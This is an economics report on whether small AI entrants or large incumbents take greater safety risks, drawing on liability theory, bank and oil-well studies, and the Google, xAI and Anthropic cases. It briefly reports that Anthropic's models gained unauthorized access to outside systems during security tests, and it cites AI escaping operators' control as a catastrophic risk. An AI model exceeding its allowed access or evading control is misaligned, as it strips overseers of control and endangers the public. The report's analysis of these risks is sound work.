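# Do small entrants or large incumbents take greater safety risks in frontier AI?

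## What do "small entrant", "large incumbent" and "safety risk" mean in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, range from Google, which had a vast advertising business before it built a chatbot, to Moonshot, a Chinese firm that started in 2023 with no other product. Economic theory gives reasons to expect a company like Google to be either more or less cautious than one like Moonshot. Which kind of company takes greater risks matters to lawmakers because several AI laws apply only to developers above a set level of computing power or revenue.

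In this report, an entrant is a company that entered frontier AI without an established business to protect. An incumbent is a company that had a large, profitable business before entering, or that now has one in AI. Real companies fit these definitions badly, partly because "large" can refer to revenue, wealth, computing power or staff.

### Four measures of size

Private AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts the annualized revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which comes to about $67 billion a year. These figures aren't directly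 comparable because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* explains. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). In late 2025, every other dedicated model developer, in China or elsewhere, had revenue under $1 billion a year.

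Wealth can mean what a company holds now (its assets) or what investors think its future profits are worth (its valuation). Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). By December 4 the shares had risen 45%, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini's source, or about a tenth of its valuation. The difference matters for safety because a disaster could destroy a valuation overnight and leave victims to collect from whatever assets remained.

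"Compute", or computing power, has two senses in AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Compute capacity is the stock of chips that a company can use at a given time. The research organisation Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the stock's peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, a million H100s would need about 14 hours to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they never reach peak speed.

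The compute a company owns is a poor guide to what its AI developers can build, because they may rent compute from others or use only part of what the company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that Google DeepMind probably uses slightly under half of the compute Google owns.

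Staff is the weakest of the four measures. Nolan reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, which makes it a mid-sized employer with one of the highest valuations in the world. Comparisons are also unreliable because companies count staff differently. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that OpenAI's headcount includes support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. The table below therefore leaves staff out.

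The table's compute column comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The valuation for SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, comes from its June share offering. The figure for Mistral, a French developer, comes from the vendor Fast.io's list *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026* and is the least reliable in the table. A dash marks a missing figure.

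| Developer | Founded | Business before frontier AI | Yearly revenue | Valuation | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (DeepMind) | 1998 | Search and advertising | Over $100bn, mostly advertising | No separate value for the AI lab | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Meta | 2004 | Social media | Over $100bn, mostly advertising | No separate value for the AI lab | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
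| Alibaba | 1999 | Online retail and cloud | Over $100bn, mostly retail | No separate value for the AI lab | – |
| OpenAI | 2015 | None | About $50bn | $1.25tn | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | About $67bn | About $2.2tn | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2023 | None; its new parent had rockets and satellites | Under $1bn before the merger | $1.77tn for all of SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
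| Mistral | 2023 | None | Under $1bn in late 2025 | About $20bn | – |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None; a hedge fund backs it | Under $1bn in late 2025 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 2019 | None | Under $1bn in late 2025 | – | – |
| Moonshot | 2023 | None | Under $1bn in late 2025 | – | – |

The figures in the compute column are a year old, so the order may have changed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the missing entries are for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's compute estimates cover five American companies, and its company database omits Alibaba because it lacks data. Any claim about how size relates to safety therefore rests mainly on American cases.

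### Age, rank and the trouble with labels

A company that is young or behind its competitors is not necessarily small, though people often use the word that way. OpenAI created the market for AI chatbots when it released ChatGPT in 2022, so it has been in that market longer than Google, which is seventeen years older. Anthropic is the youngest of the three and now has the highest sales of any dedicated AI developer.

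Capability rank changes even faster. The leader is the company with the most capable models at a given time, and a laggard is any company behind it, whatever their sizes. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, with customers unhappy about several of Anthropic's models. By early December, OpenAI's new model had disappointed, and its annualized revenue was about 20% below its own expectations. Neither company had become small in that time. Theories about leaders and laggards can therefore give different predictions from theories about firm size for the same company in the same year.

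The labels in the research literature are out of date. *AI Safety and Competition*, an economics paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci dated May 2026, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as startups, in contrast to "major tech companies" such as Google and Meta. The three did begin as startups, but that is little guide to what they now have to lose. Anthropic came to frontier AI as an entrant and is now an incumbent. It reported an adjusted operating margin of 19% for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. OpenAI is harder to classify because it has a large business but no profits, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter by Landymore's account. But investors value its expected future profits at more than a trillion dollars, so it belongs with the incumbents if the reason for watching them is that they have something to protect. xAI went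 from entrant to division of a large company by merger, so its label changed quickly with no change in its models.

### What counts as safety risk

Safety risk means the chance of serious harm multiplied by the size of that harm. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The harms include cyberattacks and biological weapons made with a model's help, and AI systems that escape their operators' control.

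Nobody can measure either factor well for a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concludes that developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Observers therefore rely on three kinds of indirect evidence: a company's disclosures, its actions, and outcomes.

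Disclosure is the easiest kind of evidence to collect. The main source is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework only states what a company intends to do, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how consistently companies follow these practices or how much the practices reduce risk. Conduct, meaning the tests a company actually ran and the releases it delayed, is mostly visible only to insiders. Harmful outcomes are visible when they are serious enough, but they are rare and depend partly on luck, so a careless developer can go years without an accident.

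The three can also conflict. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. OpenAI is still private and has filed no such document. A count of admitted problems would therefore rank Anthropic as the more dangerous company, but part of the difference is that a company must list its risks when it sells shares to the public. Safety grades from outside groups have the same problem to the extent that they rely on published material.

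### Why any company does too little

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the company whose choice causes it. Suppose a developer would bear a fifth of the damage its model might do, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Extra testing that costs $1 million would cut the expected damage by $4 million, for a net gain to society of $3 million. But the company would spend $1 million to save itself only $800,000, so it skips the test without any malice or miscalculation.

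Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure and give reasons to expect it in AI. Many harms fall on third parties, such as people depicted in AI-made sexual images without their consent. Companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Legal liability is unsettled because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build products on it and the people who use them. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

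Benefits spill over too, which complicates the picture. Choi and colleagues model a single company deciding when to release an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. Write H for the total harm if it is, L for the part the company must pay, P for its profit if the system is safe and S for the benefit that customers enjoy beyond the price they pay. The company's interest in timing matches society's only if

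(H − L) / L = S / P

which rearranges to L / H = P / (P + S). The company should pay the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. If it captures a quarter of the value it creates, it should be liable for a quarter of the damage. With a lower liability it is too eager to release, and with a much higher one it may hold back a product that society would want. The result concerns release dates. For spending on prevention, where the product is already fixed, the simpler conclusion stands: a company that pays for part of the harm buys too little safety.

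This argument applies to Google and Moonshot alike. Size matters only if it changes the share of the harm the company bears, the amount it has to lose, or the pressure it is under.

### Risk per user and total risk

Even with perfect information, the question of which company is riskier would have two answers, because risk can be measured per user or in total. If a large developer has a billion users and an expected harm of $1 per user per year, and a small developer's product is ten times as hazardous but has a hundredth of the users, then the small developer is riskier per user, but the large one has ten times the total expected harm.

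| | Users | Expected harm per user | Total expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | 1 billion | $1 | $1 billion |
| Small developer | 10 million | $10 | $100 million |

The small company is more reckless but causes a tenth as much harm as the large one, so a law that exempted it would still cover 91% of the total. That figure assumes there is only one such company; ten of them would together cause as much harm as the large one. The calculation may also understate the large developer's harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that when a single model underlies services in healthcare, finance and other sectors, one fault can affect all of them at once, so harm may grow faster than the number of users.

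This arithmetic doesn't work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The developer then has no reliable count of users, cannot watch what they do and cannot recall the copies. One capable criminal may add more risk than ten million ordinary customers. Epoch AI finds that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, has the cyber skills that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's revenue and customer numbers are almost no guide to the damage that someone could do with it. Large companies also publish weights. Amazon, for example, released an open model in December 2026.

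It also breaks down for a shared hazard, a catastrophe that would hurt every company and the public, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion whichever company caused it, and the yearly chance of causing it is one in 10,000 for the large developer and one in 1,000 for the small one. The expected yearly harm is then $100 million from the large company and $1 billion from the small one. The small company is ten times as careless, as in the table, but having few customers no longer limits the harm it can do, so it is now the main problem rather than a minor one.

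A small company may not need customers to contribute to a shared hazard. Leading developers keep internal models more capable than the ones they sell, and a loss of control could begin with one of those. But the company must be able to build a sufficiently capable model, which has been expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs are on course to pass $1 billion by 2027. A frontier developer that is small compared with Google is therefore still not small by ordinary standards.

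## Does having an established business to lose make a company more careful?

An established business gives a company two reasons to hold back a risky new product. The product may take sales from its existing ones, and a disaster may wipe out years of future profits. "Large" here refers to the value of a company's existing business, regardless of its staff or computing power. Economists developed both arguments in other industries, where they also found that, under some conditions, the company with the most to lose moves first.

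### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopoly sheltered from competition gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) traces the result to the profits the monopoly already earns. Suppose a search company makes $10 billion a year, and a chatbot that replaced search would make $12 billion. The search company would gain only $2 billion a year by launching it, while a newcomer that took the whole market would gain $12 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of the incumbent's new profit replaces old profit.

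The result is most reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete. A company that can sell both may earn more by selling them to different customers, and Gilbert describes models in which such an incumbent gains more than a newcomer would. Google can sell both search advertising and chatbot subscriptions, so the effect is probably weaker for Google than in the example.

Arrow's argument is also about speed, which is different from care. A company that delays a chatbot to protect its advertising income may do no safety testing in the meantime. The public still gets longer to prepare, but the argument doesn't imply that the incumbent's product will be safer when it is released.

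### Banks with less to lose

Franchise value, the future profit a company loses if a disaster or scandal ends its business, bears on safety more directly. The best evidence on it comes from American banks. The government insures their deposits, so depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates the problem with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and lends to a risky start-up. The owners lose little if the loan fails. If the start-up grows into an industry leader, the bank gains a profitable long-term customer, which gives its owners a reason to stop taking such risks.

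Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had worked well. Failures in the 1980s reached almost 100 banks a year, the highest rate in half a century. Legal limits on branches and interstate banking had protected banks from competition. As competition grew, their franchises lost value, and Keeley argued that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Keeley's 1988 working paper tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

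Demsetz and colleagues extended the test to more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from week to week, and franchise value by how far the bank's market value exceeded the cost of replacing its assets. A bank with a franchise worth 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar bank with none. The pattern also held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so fixed differences between well-run and badly run banks can't fully explain it. Banks with valuable franchises held more capital and spread their loans across more categories, but they didn't make fewer risky loans.

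Larger banks were better diversified, but they held less capital and did more of certain risky kinds of business, so size itself made almost no difference to overall risk. If AI companies resemble banks in this respect, an entrant that has become valuable would probably be as careful as an old company of the same value, and a big company with poor prospects would probably be less careful.

The comparison is loose, though. By the same measure, OpenAI's franchise would be worth more than eight times its assets, if its balance sheet roughly shows what they would cost to replace. The highest figure in the bank sample was 22% of assets. Another difference is that a bank can keep earning from loyal borrowers without doing anything new, while most of OpenAI's value consists of profits that investors expect from models it hasn't built yet. It could lose those profits if it stopped developing new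 models.

### When a larger franchise favours release

Suppose releasing a model early earns a company $1 billion but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys its established business. A company with $100 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $5 billion, so it waits, while one with $2 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $0.1 billion, so it releases. The expected loss equals the gain when the business is worth $20 billion.

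Choi and colleagues derive a similar rule for a company with no competitors and no way to test its product. The company releases the product only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L), where L is the company's loss in a disaster as a multiple of its profit from a safe release. L is 100 for the large company in the example, which gives a limit of about 1%, and 2 for the small one, which gives a limit of 33%.

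The company in the model can also test its product for a period before deciding whether to release it. But it can learn from release too, because a released product reveals whether it is safe and the company can withdraw it. If the two periods matter equally, waiting to test makes sense only when tests would catch more than half of unsafe products. With weaker tests, the company releases at once or never. A cautious company with a lot to lose therefore won't necessarily test first, and tests of frontier models are still unreliable.

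All of this assumes that a company keeps its whole established business while it waits. The table shows each company's expected value if rivals would instead take a tenth of that business during the wait.

| | Company with $100 billion to lose | Company with $2 billion to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases early | $96 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Waits, and keeps its whole franchise | $100 billion | $2 billion |
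| Waits, and loses a tenth of its franchise | $90 billion | $1.8 billion |

Both companies now release, and the large one has more to gain by it: $6 billion, against $1.1 billion for the small one. Write G for the gain from early release, V for the franchise, p for the chance of disaster and c for the share of the franchise that waiting would cost. Release pays if

G + cV > pV

A bigger franchise gives a company more reason to wait if c is smaller than p, and more reason to release if c is larger. The large company in the example switches from waiting to releasing when it would lose more than 4% of its franchise by waiting.

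Choi and colleagues give reasons to think c could be high in AI. Early users supply data that improves the product. A company with a better internal model can build its next one faster. Customers also find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. These advantages may not last, but a manager who believes in them will expect to lose a lot by delaying.

### Incumbents that move first

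Gilbert and David Newbery made the classic case for a hasty incumbent in 1982. In the earlier example, the search company gained only $2 billion from a chatbot because nobody else could build one. Now suppose a newcomer can, and that if it got there first, the two companies would compete, leaving the search company with $4 billion a year and the newcomer with $5 billion. If the search company got there first and shut the newcomer out, it would keep $12 billion. Getting there first is therefore worth $8 billion to the search company but only $5 billion to the newcomer, so the incumbent will outspend it. The incumbent has more at stake because competition lowers the total profit in the market.

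Gilbert sets out the strong assumptions the argument needs: the company that spends most must be almost certain to win, its patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the conclusion can reverse when research is uncertain and the new product would completely replace the old one. An incumbent that thinks a rival is unlikely to succeed then has little reason to hurry. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also requires that the winner cannot sell the patent afterwards. If it can, a more efficient newcomer wins the race.

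No AI company has a patent that keeps others from building chatbots, so an incumbent can gain a head start but can't keep rivals out. The chance of a head start may be enough to make it rush. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) describe their earlier finding that incumbents should launch sooner than they would without competition, even if the new product takes sales from the old one and loses money at the margin.

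The best test of which force is stronger comes from the hard disk drive industry, where Clayton Christensen developed the idea of the "innovator's dilemma". Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, modelled the decisions of drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could innovate much more cheaply than entrants, but they still innovated more slowly. Their reluctance to undercut their own products explains at least 57% of the gap.

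Some incumbents attempt radical innovation and fail. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied the makers of machines that print circuits onto chips. Established firms invested more than entrants in small improvements, as the economic theory predicts, but their research on radical changes was significantly less productive than entrants' research. An incumbent can therefore be late because its research is unproductive, and outsiders may mistake the delay for caution.

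### Google before and after ChatGPT

In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released, Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to let the public use their chatbot. Executives refused because it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to a March 2023 account by Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner in The Wall Street Journal. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try restricted LaMDA demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

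This stage fits both arguments for a cautious incumbent. Google earned more than $160 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google also had a reputation for accurate results to protect. Either motive would produce the same delay, so we can't tell from it how much of Google's restraint came from concern for safety. Pre-emption fits badly, because a company determined to keep rivals out would have launched first. Reinganum's version would fit if Google thought a serious rival was unlikely.

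OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported that at a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more reputational risk than a start-up and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". His reply was close to the franchise argument, that a company with an established business to lose is more careful, but Google's policy changed about a month later. In January 2023, Nico Grant of The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a faster track for reviews.

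Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on February 8 shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it unready. Google said responsible AI remained a priority.

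The second half of the worked example describes this stage well. Google had as much to lose in February 2023 as in November 2022, and probably no better means of making a chatbot safe, but it now saw waiting as a greater risk to its business. It also had less reason to fear that its own chatbot would take sales from search, because a rival's chatbot could take them anyway. Henderson's explanation is less convincing here. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had a working chatbot early, so the delay was mainly in deciding to release it.

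Google's earlier restraint did not keep such products from the public either, because Character.AI released its chatbot in 2022. In August 2024 Google hired back Character.AI's two founders and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. This deal resembles the trade between newcomer and incumbent that Salant had in mind. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle lawsuits from families who said that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children.

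Google releases its models far more readily than it did in 2021, when it held finished chatbots back for long periods, though it documents them more fully than it did in early 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a report on tests for dangerous capabilities, but it also put the model into its search engine on launch day, which it had not done with earlier versions. In February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it labelled a preview but made available in its consumer app.

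### Who notices a safety failure, and who leaves

Dean's argument depends on reputation, which restrains a company only if people notice its failures and then take their money elsewhere. Bard's mistake about the telescope was easy to notice because any astronomer could check it. Customers have no such way to tell whether a developer skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. Reputation therefore gives companies a stronger reason to prevent embarrassing errors than rare and catastrophic ones. Even the financial damage from an embarrassing error can pass quickly, as Alphabet's shares had recovered their loss by mid-May 2023.

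A more serious failure, at Elon Musk's xAI, was widely noticed. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The images appeared in public, so victims and journalists could immediately trace them to xAI.

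Investors and at least one large customer stayed with xAI. On January 6, 2026, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. Six days later the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would add Grok to the AI systems on its networks. In February SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion.

This is only one company, and an unusual one. Its founder was rich enough to support it through a bad month, and businesses that care about such failures may never have bought Grok. Companies like Anthropic, which sell mostly to other businesses, could lose more from a comparable scandal. But most of the people Grok harmed were not paying customers, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere. Most of the visible pressure came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British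 regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and by mid-January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

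## Are companies that cannot pay for a disaster less careful?

People who never bought a careless company's product can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could lose. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Small companies become judgment-proof at lower damages, but a severe enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof, including the most valuable in the world. In this section, a company's size means its worth, which is everything its owners could lose.

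### How limited assets weaken liability

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 court judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. The paper also describes an electric utility with a net worth of $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause about $1 billion of harm in a serious accident.

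Suppose better training for the plant's operators would cost $5 million and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the training would be worth its cost to society. But the utility can't lose more than $200 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $4 million to $2 million. It would spend $5 million to save $2 million, so it skips the training.

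Suppose a precaution costs x and cuts the chance of an accident by d. Society gains from it if x is less than dH, where H is the harm an accident would do. A company worth less than H gains only if x is less than dA, where A is the company's worth. In the example, the utility would pay for the training if it were worth more than $500 million, which is half the possible harm. A company can therefore be unable to pay for all the harm and still have enough at stake to take a particular precaution.

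The utility also has too much incentive to build the plant at all. Its expected loss from accidents is $4 million, while the public's is $20 million, so the plant can be profitable for its owners even if it costs society more than it is worth.

A larger company has more to lose, and so more reason to be careful, but it cannot lose more than it is worth. The same arithmetic therefore applies to the largest AI companies if the disaster is bigger. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion could cause $10 trillion of harm, and a $20 billion precaution would again cut the chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces society's expected loss by $100 billion but the company's by only $17.5 billion, so the company skips it.

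The table shows how much of each harm the owners would bear at a $20 billion company, like Mistral, and at a $2.2 trillion company, like Anthropic.

| Harm from the disaster | Share borne by a company worth $20 billion | Share borne by a company worth $2.2 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 22% |
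| $100 trillion | 0.02% | 2.2% |

Both companies could pay for a $1 billion cyberattack, so they have the same incentive to prevent one. Only the larger company could pay in full for a disaster costing between $20 billion and $2.2 trillion, so the smaller one has less incentive to prevent it. Above $2.2 trillion, neither could pay in full, but the larger company still has 110 times as much to lose and so will take some precautions that the smaller one skips.

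The table assumes that a disaster would wipe out the company's whole market value. Victims would collect much less than that, because most of a valuation like OpenAI's is expected profit rather than assets. Valuation is therefore the better measure of how strongly liability deters a company, though whether victims would be compensated depends more on its assets.

### Negligence and strict liability

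These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that a company that cannot pay for a disaster has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence, because taking the required care removes its liability entirely instead of only making it less likely.

Under negligence, training would remove a 2% chance of the utility losing everything, compared with only one percentage point under strict liability. That makes training worthwhile for any company worth more than $250 million. The utility, which is worth less, would still skip it, but a company worth $300 million would pay for it under negligence and not under strict liability.

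Under negligence, the trillion-dollar company would instead take the $20 billion precaution, because it would save the company $35 billion. The company would still refuse any precaution that cost more than $35 billion, even one worth $100 billion to society. Negligence also works only if courts can identify the right precaution, and no court has settled what proper care means in training a frontier model.

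A company that cannot pay for a disaster has a reason to spend slightly more on precautions, which the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 and Trout (2025) describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than their price. With a 1% chance of an accident, the $5 million training effectively costs $4.95 million. This discount is too small to matter for rare disasters.

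A catastrophe that threatened everyone might leave no court to enforce a judgment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to build AI that can do all human mental work. In the model, liability would stop them from releasing it too early if it reached twice the loss that each would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers because they can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. Shavell's model gives a reason to doubt this, because a liability that large is far more than any developer is worth, and the developer would ignore most of it even if the courts survived.

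### Small drillers in Texas

The best test of Shavell's argument comes from oil and gas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that required every producer to post a bond. Producers usually bought the bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer went out of business and left pollution behind, so a producer could no longer leave the state with the whole bill by going bankrupt.

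Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, ranked drillers by size. The smallest, which together accounted for a fifth of the state's output, had left nearly all of the orphan wells (unplugged wells with no surviving operator) and committed about 95% of the rule violations. This alone doesn't prove that limited liability was the cause, because small firms may also be less skilled or less experienced.

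The bond law helps to separate these explanations because it changed what drillers had to lose without changing their skill. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, and the renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet. A firm with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond. Safe firms typically paid 1% to 2.5% of that a year, or $250 to $625, while firms that insurers considered risky could pay $2,500 to $3,750 or more and might also have to put up collateral.

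The law raised the share of firms leaving the industry in the year it took effect by 5 to 7 percentage points, and nearly all the additional firms that left were small. Boomhower reports that among firms producing since before 1997, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left that year, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

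| Outcome | Change, all firms | Change, smallest 80% of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing firms | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | – |

The blowout records don't reliably identify the operator, so Boomhower couldn't split them by operator size. The fall is 51% when measured against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law. Violations by large drillers didn't change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), while some of the small drillers with the worst records left altogether. The results for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for departures because they rest mainly on comparing the years before and after the law, when other things may also have changed.

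The study gives good evidence that limited liability makes small firms less careful, but this finding is harder to apply to frontier AI. Four-fifths of the Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is much larger. Insurers could also estimate the main risk fairly accurately, because they knew how deep each well was and roughly what it would cost to plug. They have no comparable figures for an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

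### Large companies that limit what they can lose

A large company can deliberately make part of its business judgment-proof by handing dangerous work to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time injured workers sue. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this practice in trades where workers may fall ill long after their exposure to a hazard. They analysed the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the growth of liability in the 1970s to small corporations entering risky sectors.

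Boomhower points out that the industries in such comparisons differ in many ways besides their exposure to lawsuits, and any of those differences could attract small firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Anna Alberini and David Austin, also casts some doubt on the result. It compares American states over time and finds that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have moved into riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

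Alberini and Austin's separate study of spills, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that the pattern depends on the chemical. In states with strict liability, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. The liability rule did not further explain spills of halogenated solvents. The evidence that liability deters small firms less than large ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to more small firms.

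A company can get similar protection from a subsidiary, a legally separate company that it owns. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic waste only if the parent ran the waste operations itself, or if a court has grounds under ordinary company law to disregard the legal separation between the two (FindLaw, *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*).

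Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave new protection to companies in those regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference as a natural experiment. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They spent less on equipment and methods that reduce pollution, and their production did not rise. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the fall in one kind of pollution-reducing activity at 15% to 17%. In a presentation of the work, Akey and Appel reported that the subsidiaries closest to insolvency drove the rise in emissions, as Shavell's argument predicts.

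Companies can also sell a liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed American oil and gas wells as they changed owners. Wells that earned little were especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue. The wells produced about as much as before, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a nearly exhausted well can be worth less than the cost of closing it safely.

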